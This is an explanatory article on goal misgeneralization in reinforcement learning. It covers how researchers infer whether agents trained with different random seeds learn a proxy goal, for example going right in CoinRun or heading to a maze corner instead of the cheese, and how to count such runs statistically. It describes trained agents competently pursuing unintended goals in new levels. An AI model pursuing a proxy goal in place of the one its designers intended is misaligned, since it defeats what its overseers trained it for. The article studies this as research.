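# How many random seeds learn a proxy goal in reinforcement learning goal misgeneralization experiments

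## Training runs, random seeds and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that the designer attaches to desired outcomes. Sometimes two different goals earn the same reward throughout training, and the program learns the one its designer did not intend. The error stays hidden until the program meets a situation in which the two goals require different behavior, and it then competently pursues the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it in reinforcement learning with neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), taking the name from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) by Shah, Varma and colleagues. Training involves chance, however, so two programs trained the same way can turn out different. Measuring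 what share of them learns the unintended goal requires repeating the training many times.

### Agents, rewards and levels

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the game or maze it acts in. At each step the agent receives an observation, often a picture of the screen, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these experiments the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a level is one generated instance of the game or maze.

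*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses simple 8×8 mazes, each containing an object such as a red cross. The agent starts somewhere in the maze, sees it as a picture, and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode stops after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. An agent that reaches the cross on its eighth move therefore scores 0.3, and one that never finds it scores −20. The agent isn't told whether the reward depends on the object's colour or its shape, and has only the pixels to go on.

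Nearly all the experiments on goal misgeneralization in games and mazes use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The current policy plays for a while, and PPO then changes the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and those that turned out worse become less probable. A second component, the critic, supplies the expectation by estimating how much reward is still to come from a given position. PPO also limits each change. At a common setting, once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was during play, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective in that round. Langosco and colleagues repeated this cycle for 200 million steps per agent, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Nobody writes a goal into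 the network. Training moves the weights towards behaviour that brought reward, and observers infer a goal from how the trained agent behaves.

### Why the levels are random

An agent that meets the same maze every time can succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of the game Zelda came close to the maximum score on it but often did worse than a random policy on new levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, to measure this problem. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially better on those levels than on unseen ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents that did best met a new level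 in every episode, about two million levels over a training run.

Supplying that many levels is practical only if a program builds them, a technique called procedural generation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) released Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun and a maze. The generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. To show the effect of this variation, the researchers also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels of the sequence. When the researchers then chose levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

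Other experiments use gridworlds, small mazes in which the agent moves from square to square. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues wrote three for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), each with a 15×15 grid. Instead of a picture, the agent receives a table of yes-or-no values that record, for example, whether a square contains a wall or cheese. Gridworlds lack the visual clutter of Procgen, but they give the experimenter close control over what each level contains.

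Random levels force an agent to learn skills that work in places it has never seen, such as finding a route or dodging an enemy, but they don't determine what the agent will use those skills for. Langosco and colleagues treat varied levels as a precondition of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that had only memorized moves would break down in a new place. Their other precondition is that a different goal correlates with the reward during training and diverges from it later. They consider both conditions weak because almost any realistic task meets them, and they stress that meeting both does not guarantee that an agent will learn the wrong goal.

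### The exit beside the red door

A hypothetical maze game has a plain grey exit tile and the same scoring as Brown and Young's mazes: +1 for reaching the exit, −0.1 for every other move, and 200 steps at most. The generator draws a new maze for each episode and puts the exit in a new place. It always puts a red door right beside the exit, so an agent that walks up to the door is standing on the exit tile. Reaching the exit is the intended goal, which the designer rewards and wants agents to pursue in new mazes too. Walking up to the red door is a proxy goal, which earns the same or nearly the same reward in training but not in new situations. An agent with either goal would take the same routes and collect the same reward in training, so training scores could not show which goal it had learned.

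Suppose a new maze has the exit eight moves to the left of the agent and the red door to the right. One agent turns left and scores 0.3. A second agent turns right, takes the shortest path to the door and stays there until time runs out, scoring −20. It can still find routes but uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal, so this is goal misgeneralization. A third agent, which has never seen a door without an exit beside it, bumps into walls and drifts in circles. It also scores −20, but this is a capability failure because it is not effectively pursuing the door or anything else. Since both failures can produce the same score, a low score in a new maze is not enough to diagnose a proxy goal without also checking where the agent went.

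Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, where it could follow an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. Its competence made the outcome worse, since standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

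Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. If the exit lay behind an obstacle the agent had never learned to cross, missing it would count as a capability failure, even if the agent then walked competently to the door. Under this definition, an agent has a goal when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the network represents that task internally.

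In all of these cases, the reward matches the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the goal that a developer or user supplies does not fully match the intended one. In the red-door game, the designer rewards exits and not doors, as intended. The problem is in the training levels, where the difference between seeking exits and seeking doors never affected the reward.

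A separating level is one where pursuing the proxy goal lowers the agent's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "distinguishing". By their definition, a level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. The reverse isn't required, because the definition only concerns whether training in the level can count against the proxy. The separating fraction, α, is the proportion of training levels that are separating. In the red-door game α is 0, so no amount of training would give an agent evidence against pursuing the door.

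### One recipe, many seeds

A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula with a starting number, the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence again, and a different seed gives a different one. In a training run the seed fixes the elements that the designer leaves to chance. For Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, these were the network's starting weights and the levels on which the agent trained. Everything else makes up the recipe: the environment, the reward, the network, the algorithm and its settings. A run is one training of one agent from one seed. (CoinRun's designers also give each single level a number and call it a seed, but that number generates one level and has no say over the rest of a run.)

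Suppose someone runs the red-door recipe 100 times with 100 different seeds. All 100 agents learn to reach the exit, and their training scores are nearly identical. They are then tested in new mazes where the door and the exit are far apart. The fraction of agents that head for the door estimates the recipe's proxy share, the fraction of its runs whose agents pursue the proxy goal.

We can't predict from the set-up what share of seeds will learn the proxy goal. Shah and colleagues note that when two solutions do equally well in training, which one emerges depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions). If those leanings are strong, they could determine the result in nearly every run. For example, if the proxy is a bright red door and the intended goal is a grey tile on a grey floor, the door might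 have much higher salience, meaning that a given network and training algorithm pick it up more strongly. The proxy share would then be close to 100%. If the two features have about equal salience, small accidents early in a run might determine which goal it learns, and the share could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

The proxy share counts agents and is easy to confuse with measures that count episodes, such as the preference rate, which is the fraction of one agent's test episodes in which it reaches a given object first. A training recipe whose agents all go to the door in half of their episodes is quite different from one that produces 50 agents that consistently go to the door and 50 that consistently go to the exit, even though the average over all episodes is the same.

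Training time is one obstacle to finding out how many seeds learn a proxy goal. If a standard Procgen run takes 30 hours on one graphics processor, 100 runs would take 3,000 hours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, but they first simplified a Procgen maze to cut each run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes.

If a training recipe gives almost every agent the same proxy goal, systems that separate teams train in similar ways would tend to share the mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. If the goal varies with the seed, a comparison might well reveal the problem, but a test of one agent is weak evidence about the next. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found similar variation outside reinforcement learning, including in models for medical images and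 language. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed scored equally well on data like their training data but behaved differently under tests designed to probe them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold after the model is retrained from another seed.

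## How an agent's goal is identified and how runs are counted

To estimate what share of agents learn a proxy goal, researchers first infer each agent's goal from its test episodes, then count the agents that pursue the proxy. In the small-maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, each agent trained in mazes that held a single object, such as a yellow line, so seeking yellow things and seeking lines earned the same reward. The test mazes held two objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. Reaching either object ended the episode, so every episode that finished in time gave one choice. The researchers tested all agents on the same 1,000 levels, none of which had appeared in training. They also measured how long each agent took, to check that it could still find its way. For most set-ups, they trained 100 agents from different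 seeds.

Agents fall into four classes in the results: those that pursue the intended goal, those that pursue the proxy, those with no clear preference and those that have lost their competence. Whether an agent counts as pursuing the proxy depends on what the designer wanted. An agent that goes to the yellow gem is pursuing a proxy goal if the designer wanted it to seek lines, but the intended goal if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot every agent as a dot, with preference on one axis and episode length on the other, so readers have to choose cut-offs to work out what share of agents pursue the proxy.

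The proxy share also depends on which agents are included in the denominator. Suppose that, of 100 agents, 60 pursue the proxy, 25 pursue the intended goal, 10 have no clear preference and 5 are incapable. The proxy share is 60% if we count all the agents, 63% if we leave out the incapable ones, and 71% if we also leave out those with no clear preference.

### Levels that force a choice

Moving the goal to a random place does not always separate it from the proxy. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained in mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region, then tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. If the cheese lies on the path to the top-right corner, an agent heading for the corner will collect it anyway.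 The researchers therefore kept only mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the training region. Together, these filters removed nearly half of the 10,000 randomly drawn mazes, leaving 5,239.

Langosco and colleagues took an agent trained on yellow lines and tested it with a yellow gem and a red line, excluding cases in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the remaining 102 cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead changed the maze generator to remove dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without stepping on the other.

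They also found a fault in the original test. The game shrinks its 512×512-pixel picture to 64×64 pixels before the agent receives it, and this erased the line in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem in about 20%. If the two losses are independent, an agent with no preference that goes to whatever it can see would reach the gem first in about 65% of levels. The 89% result still suggests a preference for the gem, but 50% is the wrong baseline.

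### Contact by accident

Even when a level forces a choice, an agent can bump into an object it isn't looking for. In CoinRun, an agent running to the right-hand end of the level will sometimes hit a coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by working out how many coins an agent would collect if it couldn't see them. This gives an expected miss rate, below 100%, for an agent that ignores coins. Their agents missed coins less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The gap could come from a weak tendency to seek coins in every agent or from a few agents that sought them, and the average miss rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

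Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the same thing in their small mazes. When they tested an agent in mazes containing a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of episodes. An agent that pursues only the gem should therefore reach the gem first about 80% of the time, and they treat 80% as full preference. An agent that pursues only the other object should reach the gem first about 20% of the time.

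A measured rate between 20% and 80% has to be converted to find how often the agent set out for the gem. Suppose it sets out for the gem in a fraction q of its episodes and for the line in the rest, and in either case reaches the other one first by accident 20% of the time. It will then reach the gem first in a fraction 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q of episodes, so a measured rate of 65% means that it set out for the gem in 75% of episodes. The 20% accident rate applies to these 5×5 mazes and would have to be measured again for a larger maze or one with dead ends.

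Agents trained to find a red line on a black background sometimes had rates above 80% when tested with a red line and a blue or green one. An agent that ignores the second line should accidentally touch it about as often as it would an invisible object, so a rate above 80% suggests that the agent steers around the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents may mistake the blue and green lines for walls.

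### Checking competence

An agent that moves at random in a small maze usually reaches an object before time runs out, and it reaches each object about equally often. Its preference rate will therefore be close to 50%, like that of a skilled agent with no preference between the objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek distinguish the two kinds of agent by mean episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps on average to reach a goal, and a random one takes 96.

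The mean number of steps per episode can be misleading. Episodes in these mazes stop after 500 steps, so an agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of levels and gets stuck in the other 40% has a mean of about 200. That is worse than random movement, even though the agent is fully competent in most levels and its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this. Also reporting the median, or the fraction of episodes that time out, would reveal such cases. Brown and Young count timeouts. They run 100 episodes for each pair of objects and record whether the agent reaches the first object, the second, or neither within 200 steps.

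In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues count a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck, and goal misgeneralization when it reaches the end of the level without getting the coin. They measured capability failure in levels like those used in training, and goal misgeneralization in levels with randomly placed coins. The capability figure therefore doesn't show how often agents died in the random-coin levels, though any agent that reached the end of one had clearly kept its skill at running and jumping. A slide presentation by Langosco and colleagues illustrates capability failure with an agent that sees the game with corrupted contrast.

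### Agents and devices

Counting objects works when the researcher already has two candidate goals. A more general method would judge from the path alone whether it looks like the pursuit of any goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed such a method, which compares two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. In the first, the system is a device that reacts mechanically to what is in front of it, following rules such as "If there is a wall ahead, turn right." In the second, it is an agent in a narrower sense than usual, meaning that it has a goal and mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison.

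In a gridworld the calculation begins with a list of possible goals, one for each square the system could reach, all equally probable at the outset. For each goal it gives the probability that a system with that goal would have produced the trajectory, if it took a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since nobody knows how error-prone the system is, the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1. Averaging over the goals as well gives p_agt(τ), the probability of the trajectory τ under the agent explanation. A similar average over devices gives p_dev(τ). If the two explanations start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

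P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

A system walks ten steps straight to a certain square, through a maze in which only one of the four moves is best at each step. A device that moves at random would produce this path about once in a million tries, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. An agent with that square as its goal and an ε of 0.1 would produce it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. We didn't know the goal in advance, so if there are 400 squares we divide by 400, which leaves about 0.09%, still some 900 times the probability under random movement. The full calculation also includes devices with useful reflexes, which can produce simple paths much more often than random movement does.

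Under the definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The same calculation ranks the possible goals by how well each accounts for a trajectory. Langosco and colleagues tested the calculation in a 20×20 gridworld on four kinds of trajectory, which they generated with written rules instead of trained networks. In the in-distribution trajectories, the agent goes straight to the goal in its usual place. In the misgeneralizing ones, the goal has moved, but the agent still takes the shortest route to the old place. In the capability failures, the agent wanders at random for 50 steps unless it happens on a memorized route. In the robust trajectories, it goes straight to the goal wherever the goal is.

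| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation, and each extra unit makes the path about 2.7 times less probable. For the misgeneralizing paths, the gap of 15.9 gives odds of millions to one for the agent explanation. The result for capability failure is much closer, with odds of about 14 to 1 for the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues found a similarly close result for a system that moved at random for 100 steps. Neither explanation fitted it well, and the device explanation had a probability of 92%. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was much more clearly a device, because a simple reflex explains its movement.

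The robust paths and the misgeneralizing paths get the same score, so only the reward distinguishes success from pursuing a wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition of goal-directedness but not of low reward.

Systems that change goals partway through are also difficult to classify. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device explanation fit better than the agent explanation until they allowed for a change of goal, after which the agent explanation fit much better. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for such changes, so an agent that walks towards a corner and then turns aside for nearby cheese could look like a device.

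The method is also hard to use outside small gridworlds. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible prior probabilities for goals is generally difficult, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They add that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into the scheme.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to behavioural measures of goals in general. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and we would need precise definitions of these goals to tell which. Once two mice react to each other, the calculation becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a chosen formal model fits a system and cannot be objective. Orseau and colleagues largely agree, since they call their probability subjective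 and let it depend on the observer's prior knowledge.

I don't think this objection much weakens a count of proxy goals, because the researcher names two candidates beforehand and only needs to know which one predicts the agent's choices. But it is still unclear how finely to specify a goal. An agent that runs right in CoinRun might be seeking the end of the level or the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals could explain the behaviour they saw, and consider it enough to show that one plausible proxy exists. A proxy share is likewise the proportion of agents whose behaviour fits the named proxy in the chosen tests.

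### Preference rate and proxy share

Suppose 100 agents from one recipe each play 1,000 test episodes in the small mazes, and over all 100,000 episodes they reach the gem first 50% of the time. Every agent might go to the gem about half the time. Their individual rates would then differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and nearly all would fall between 45% and 55%. Alternatively, half the agents might pursue only the gem and reach it first 80% of the time, while the other half pursue only the line and reach the gem first 20% of the time. The standard deviation between agents would then be 30 points. If the gem is the proxy, the proxy share is zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

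The pooled rate can differ from the proxy share even when every agent has a settled goal. If 70 agents score 80% and 30 score 20%, the pooled rate is 62% but the proxy share is 70%. If all 100 agents pursue the gem and score 80%, the pooled rate is 80% but the proxy share is 100%. A performance curve averaged over seeds also hides the split between agents.

An agent with a middling preference rate may still choose systematically. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that forced a choice. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, but a statistical model that used three distances in each maze predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the decision square and to the top-right corner. Its goal depended partly on the layout, so a different selection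 of test mazes would have given a different preference rate. Checking for a pattern like this is worthwhile before putting an agent in the "no clear preference" class.

An experiment can train many agents without showing what share of seeds learn a proxy goal. Brown and Young trained 298 agents and summarized their preferences as Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, but they used only one seed for each training history. They argue that having many related histories partly makes up for the lack of repeats. That is reasonable for trends across histories, but one seed per history can't show how much agents with the same history differ. The 15 maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have the same limitation, because each trained with a different size of cheese region. Mini and colleagues took theirs from this set.

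### How many runs are enough

More test episodes make the estimate for one agent more precise, but only more runs improve the estimate of the proxy share. With 100 episodes, an agent's preference rate has a standard error of at most 5 points, enough to distinguish 80% from 20%. With 100 runs split evenly between two goals, the proxy share also has a standard error of 5 points, giving a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. If each of those runs had 1,000 test episodes, treating the 100,000 pooled episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.16 points, about 30 times too small.

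Small samples are especially weak evidence that every seed learns the same goal. If a fraction m of seeds learns a different goal, the chance of seeing none of them in n independent runs is (1 − m)ⁿ. When all n runs learn the same goal, setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the upper limit on m at one-sided 95% confidence. For ten runs, the limit is 26%. The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception, which is 29 if m is 10% and 299 if m is 1%. The table also shows the computing time at 30 hours per run, as for Langosco and colleagues' agents, and at 40 minutes per run, as in the simplified maze.

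| Runs, all with the same goal | Largest minority still possible | Hours at 30 hours per run | Hours at 40 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 90 | 2 |
| 5 | 45% | 150 | 3 |
| 10 | 26% | 300 | 7 |
| 29 | 10% | 870 | 19 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 67 |
| 299 | 1% | 8,970 | 199 |

For larger samples, a run of n seeds with no exceptions is compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 seeds. One exception in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. These figures apply to a single training recipe and assume that the researchers report every seed they ran.

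### Whether two runs agree

The proxy share also determines how often two runs of a recipe learn the same goal. If a fraction p of runs learns the proxy and the rest learn the intended goal, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 82% when p is 0.9. With more than two possible goals, we square each goal's share and add the results, so shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%. Undecided agents need separate treatment, because two agents without a clear preference don't necessarily behave alike.

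If each run independently learns the proxy goal with probability p and otherwise learns the intended goal, the chance that ten runs all learn the same goal is p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 0.5, this is about 0.2%, so the goal would almost certainly vary among the ten runs. The chance rises to 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99. When p is 0.9 and two runs learn the same goal, that goal is the proxy about 99% of the time.

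## One proxy goal in nearly every run: CoinRun, corner mazes and keys

Some training setups seem to produce a proxy goal in nearly every run when nothing in training distinguishes it from the intended goal. The best-known cases are three games that Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen: CoinRun with the coin always at the right end of the level, a maze with the cheese always in the top right corner, and a maze with keys and chests. The evidence that most seeds behave alike is fairly good for CoinRun but thin for the other two.

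All three experiments use the same training setup. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The network follows the design of IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning system, but without its memory, so the agent acts on the current frame alone. Convolutional layers, which pick out patterns in the picture, feed two separate parts, the critic and an actor that chooses the next action. The setup discounts future reward by 0.1% per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90% of an immediate one.

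### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still went to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

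Shah and colleagues got the same result with a quite different training setup. They used another algorithm, V-MPO, a network with memory, and nearly 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. They trained agents from ten seeds and tested each in 1,000 episodes. When the coin was placed randomly, the average reward was almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that the agents got it only by chance.

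Shah and colleagues report averages, not results for each seed, but the averages still limit how many of the ten agents could have been seeking the coin. Suppose an agent that can't see the coin hits it in half of the levels, for an average reward of 5, while a coin-seeker that can see it gets it nearly every time, for an average close to 10. Making the coin visible would then raise the group's average by about 0.5 if one of the ten agents sought the coin, and by about 1.5 if three did. A nearly unchanged average makes it unlikely that several agents had learned the intended goal, though all of them could still have been slightly attracted to the coin.

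Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) give more exact figures in *CoinRun*. They trained a standard agent on the same number of levels and steps as Langosco and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%.

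With so many test levels, the gap of 3.6 points is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean the agent was seeking the coin. The agent also dodged monsters and lava, so it lived long enough to run into more coins than the simple program did. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked at individual levels. In one, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Testing the same agent with an invisible coin, as Shah and colleagues did, would have been a better control because it holds the agent's skill constant.

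Armstrong and colleagues mainly aimed to correct the agent's goal. Their method produced two candidate goals from what the agent saw in the new levels, a person picked the right one, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. This agent turned back for coins it had passed, yet it got the coin in only 71.70% of levels. A score of 59% is therefore closer to a coin-seeker's score than it would seem on a scale up to 100%, which leaves a narrow range for classifying agents by score alone. Armstrong and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used for the standard agent, and their figures appear to come from a single run. The figures are precise for one agent but don't show how ordinary CoinRun agents vary from seed to seed.

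### A wall the agent can walk through

At least two proxies fit the training levels: going right and seeking the tall wall at the end. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or turn back after passing through it. Their agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The critic in the same network assigned high value to being near the wall. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin had no significant effect at any stage. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then walked away from that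 position.

The researchers also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out in these maps at least as much as the coin. The researchers treat the maps cautiously because they sometimes showed dangerous buzzsaws raising the estimate, and because the coin could still have had some influence.

The mismatch is possible because PPO uses the critic only during training, and the actor alone selects actions. In the training levels, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were in the same place, so an actor that went right never conflicted with a critic that valued the wall. Each successful episode also ended at the coin, so the actor was never trained to stop after arriving.

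Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the intended goal. A count of proxy goals therefore has to specify whether it is based on the agent's behaviour or on its critic. This agent's goal would be "go right" based on behaviour and "reach the wall" based on the critic. Both are proxies, so the distinction wouldn't change a simple count of proxy against coin, but it would matter for predicting what the agent does in a level where the wall is somewhere else. The 114 episodes appear to come from one agent, so they show that its behaviour is very stable but not how many seeds have the same mismatch between actor and critic.

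### Cheese in the corner

The second game is Procgen's maze, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues, at the suggestion of the researcher Evan Hubinger, always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, then put it in a random place for the test. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

Unlike the proxy in CoinRun, which is a direction, this proxy is a place. Walls block an agent that only moves up and right, so to reach the corner it has to find a route that may lead down or left for a while. The agent did this competently in mazes it had never seen. Langosco and colleagues report average rewards and describe the behaviour in words. They do not give the percentage of mazes in which the agent went to the corner, or how often it picked up cheese that lay on its route.

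Mini and colleagues studied an agent, trained in a similar way, that is hard to classify as having learned either the proxy goal or the intended one. The cheese was not always in the corner itself during training, so going straight to the corner sometimes missed it and α was above zero. In mazes where the agent had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and its choice depended partly on the layout. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals and that the surroundings affected which one it pursued. They also found eleven channels in the network, each a grid of numbers computed from the picture, that track the position of the cheese. They could partly redirect the agent by changing these numbers.

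Any cut-off misdescribes this agent. If reaching the cheese in more than half of the mazes is enough, the agent counts as pursuing the intended goal, although it failed to reach the cheese more than a quarter of the time. If the cut-off is 80%, it counts as having no clear preference, although its choices depended fairly predictably on the maze layout. If ten seeds all produced agents like this one, the proxy share would be zero under either rule, even though all ten would sometimes go to the corner instead of the cheese. Reporting how often each agent takes the cheese when it is near and when it is far away would be more informative.

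### More keys than chests

The third game, Keys and Chests, is a maze based on Procgen's Heist. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest, uses up the key and receives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio.

In a training level with, say, 3 keys and 6 chests, each key opens one chest, so the agent should collect every key. In a test level with 6 keys and 3 chests, half of the keys are useless. Langosco and colleagues' agent still went out of its way to collect all 6 keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it was also distracted by the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, with chests still unopened.

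Collecting keys matches the training reward less closely than going right does. An agent that only collected keys would never open a chest and would earn nothing in training, so Langosco and colleagues describe the goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that one reason the agent may have learned this goal is that it succeeds at finding keys more often than at opening chests.

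Pursuing the proxy can also have little effect on reward. If the agent spends 50 extra steps on useless keys and then opens the last chest, the discounted reward for that chest falls by about 5%, and the undiscounted score does not change. The agent loses the whole reward for a chest only if it never gets there, for example because it is still chasing the keys on the display. Langosco and colleagues found that the average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training. Part of that drop might come from how many chests an agent could open in each kind of level, so it doesn't directly measure how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy.

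Calculating the share of agents that learn the proxy goal in this game would require a rule for how much key-collecting is too much. The rule would have to distinguish an agent that crosses the maze for every key, and is clearly pursuing the wrong goal, from one that takes a single extra key on its way to a chest. One option is to record the fraction of surplus keys that each agent picks up while it could be opening a chest. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's habit but don't give such a figure.

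### What "consistent across ten random seeds" can show

In the conference version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in each experiment is "consistent across ten random seeds". In another version, they refer only to "multiple random seeds". They don't break the results down by seed, and a set of their conference slides doesn't mention seeds.

If "consistent" means that all ten agents pursued the proxy, a recipe that produces proxy-seekers half the time is a very poor explanation, because it would give that result only about once in a thousand attempts. Up to 26% of seeds could still learn something else, at the 95% confidence level. But "consistent" can also describe a pattern with an exception or two. With one exception among the ten, the upper limit rises to 39%. With two, it rises to 51%, so an even split can no longer be ruled out.

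It's also unclear what criterion each agent had to meet. Someone watching videos might call ten CoinRun agents consistent if each usually ran past the coin, even if some picked it up more often than chance would explain. The sentence also covers the yellow-line maze, so it groups four recipes that might have quite different proxy shares.

For CoinRun, the ten agents that Shah and colleagues trained strengthen the case. If both recipes had the same proxy share and all 20 agents pursued the proxy, the upper limit on exceptions would fall from 26% to 14%. But the recipes differ in algorithm, network and number of levels, so pooling their runs isn't really justified. More importantly, the outcome stayed the same despite a large change in the recipe, which we wouldn't expect if the result depended on some quirk of PPO or on the lack of memory. For the corner maze and for Keys and Chests, the claim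 about most seeds rests mainly on the single sentence about consistency.

High agreement between seeds would fit the general view of Shah and colleagues, who expect the built-in biases of the network and algorithm to typically make one of two possible goals much more likely than the other.

### How researchers arrived at these examples

Researchers choose which demonstrations to publish because the agents in them misgeneralize. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and that these examples therefore provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. One of these examples is Monster Gridworld, a 14×14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Picking up an apple gives a reward of +1, and picking up a shield gives none. Touching a monster gives −1 unless the agent is holding a shield, in which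 case the monster and the shield both disappear.

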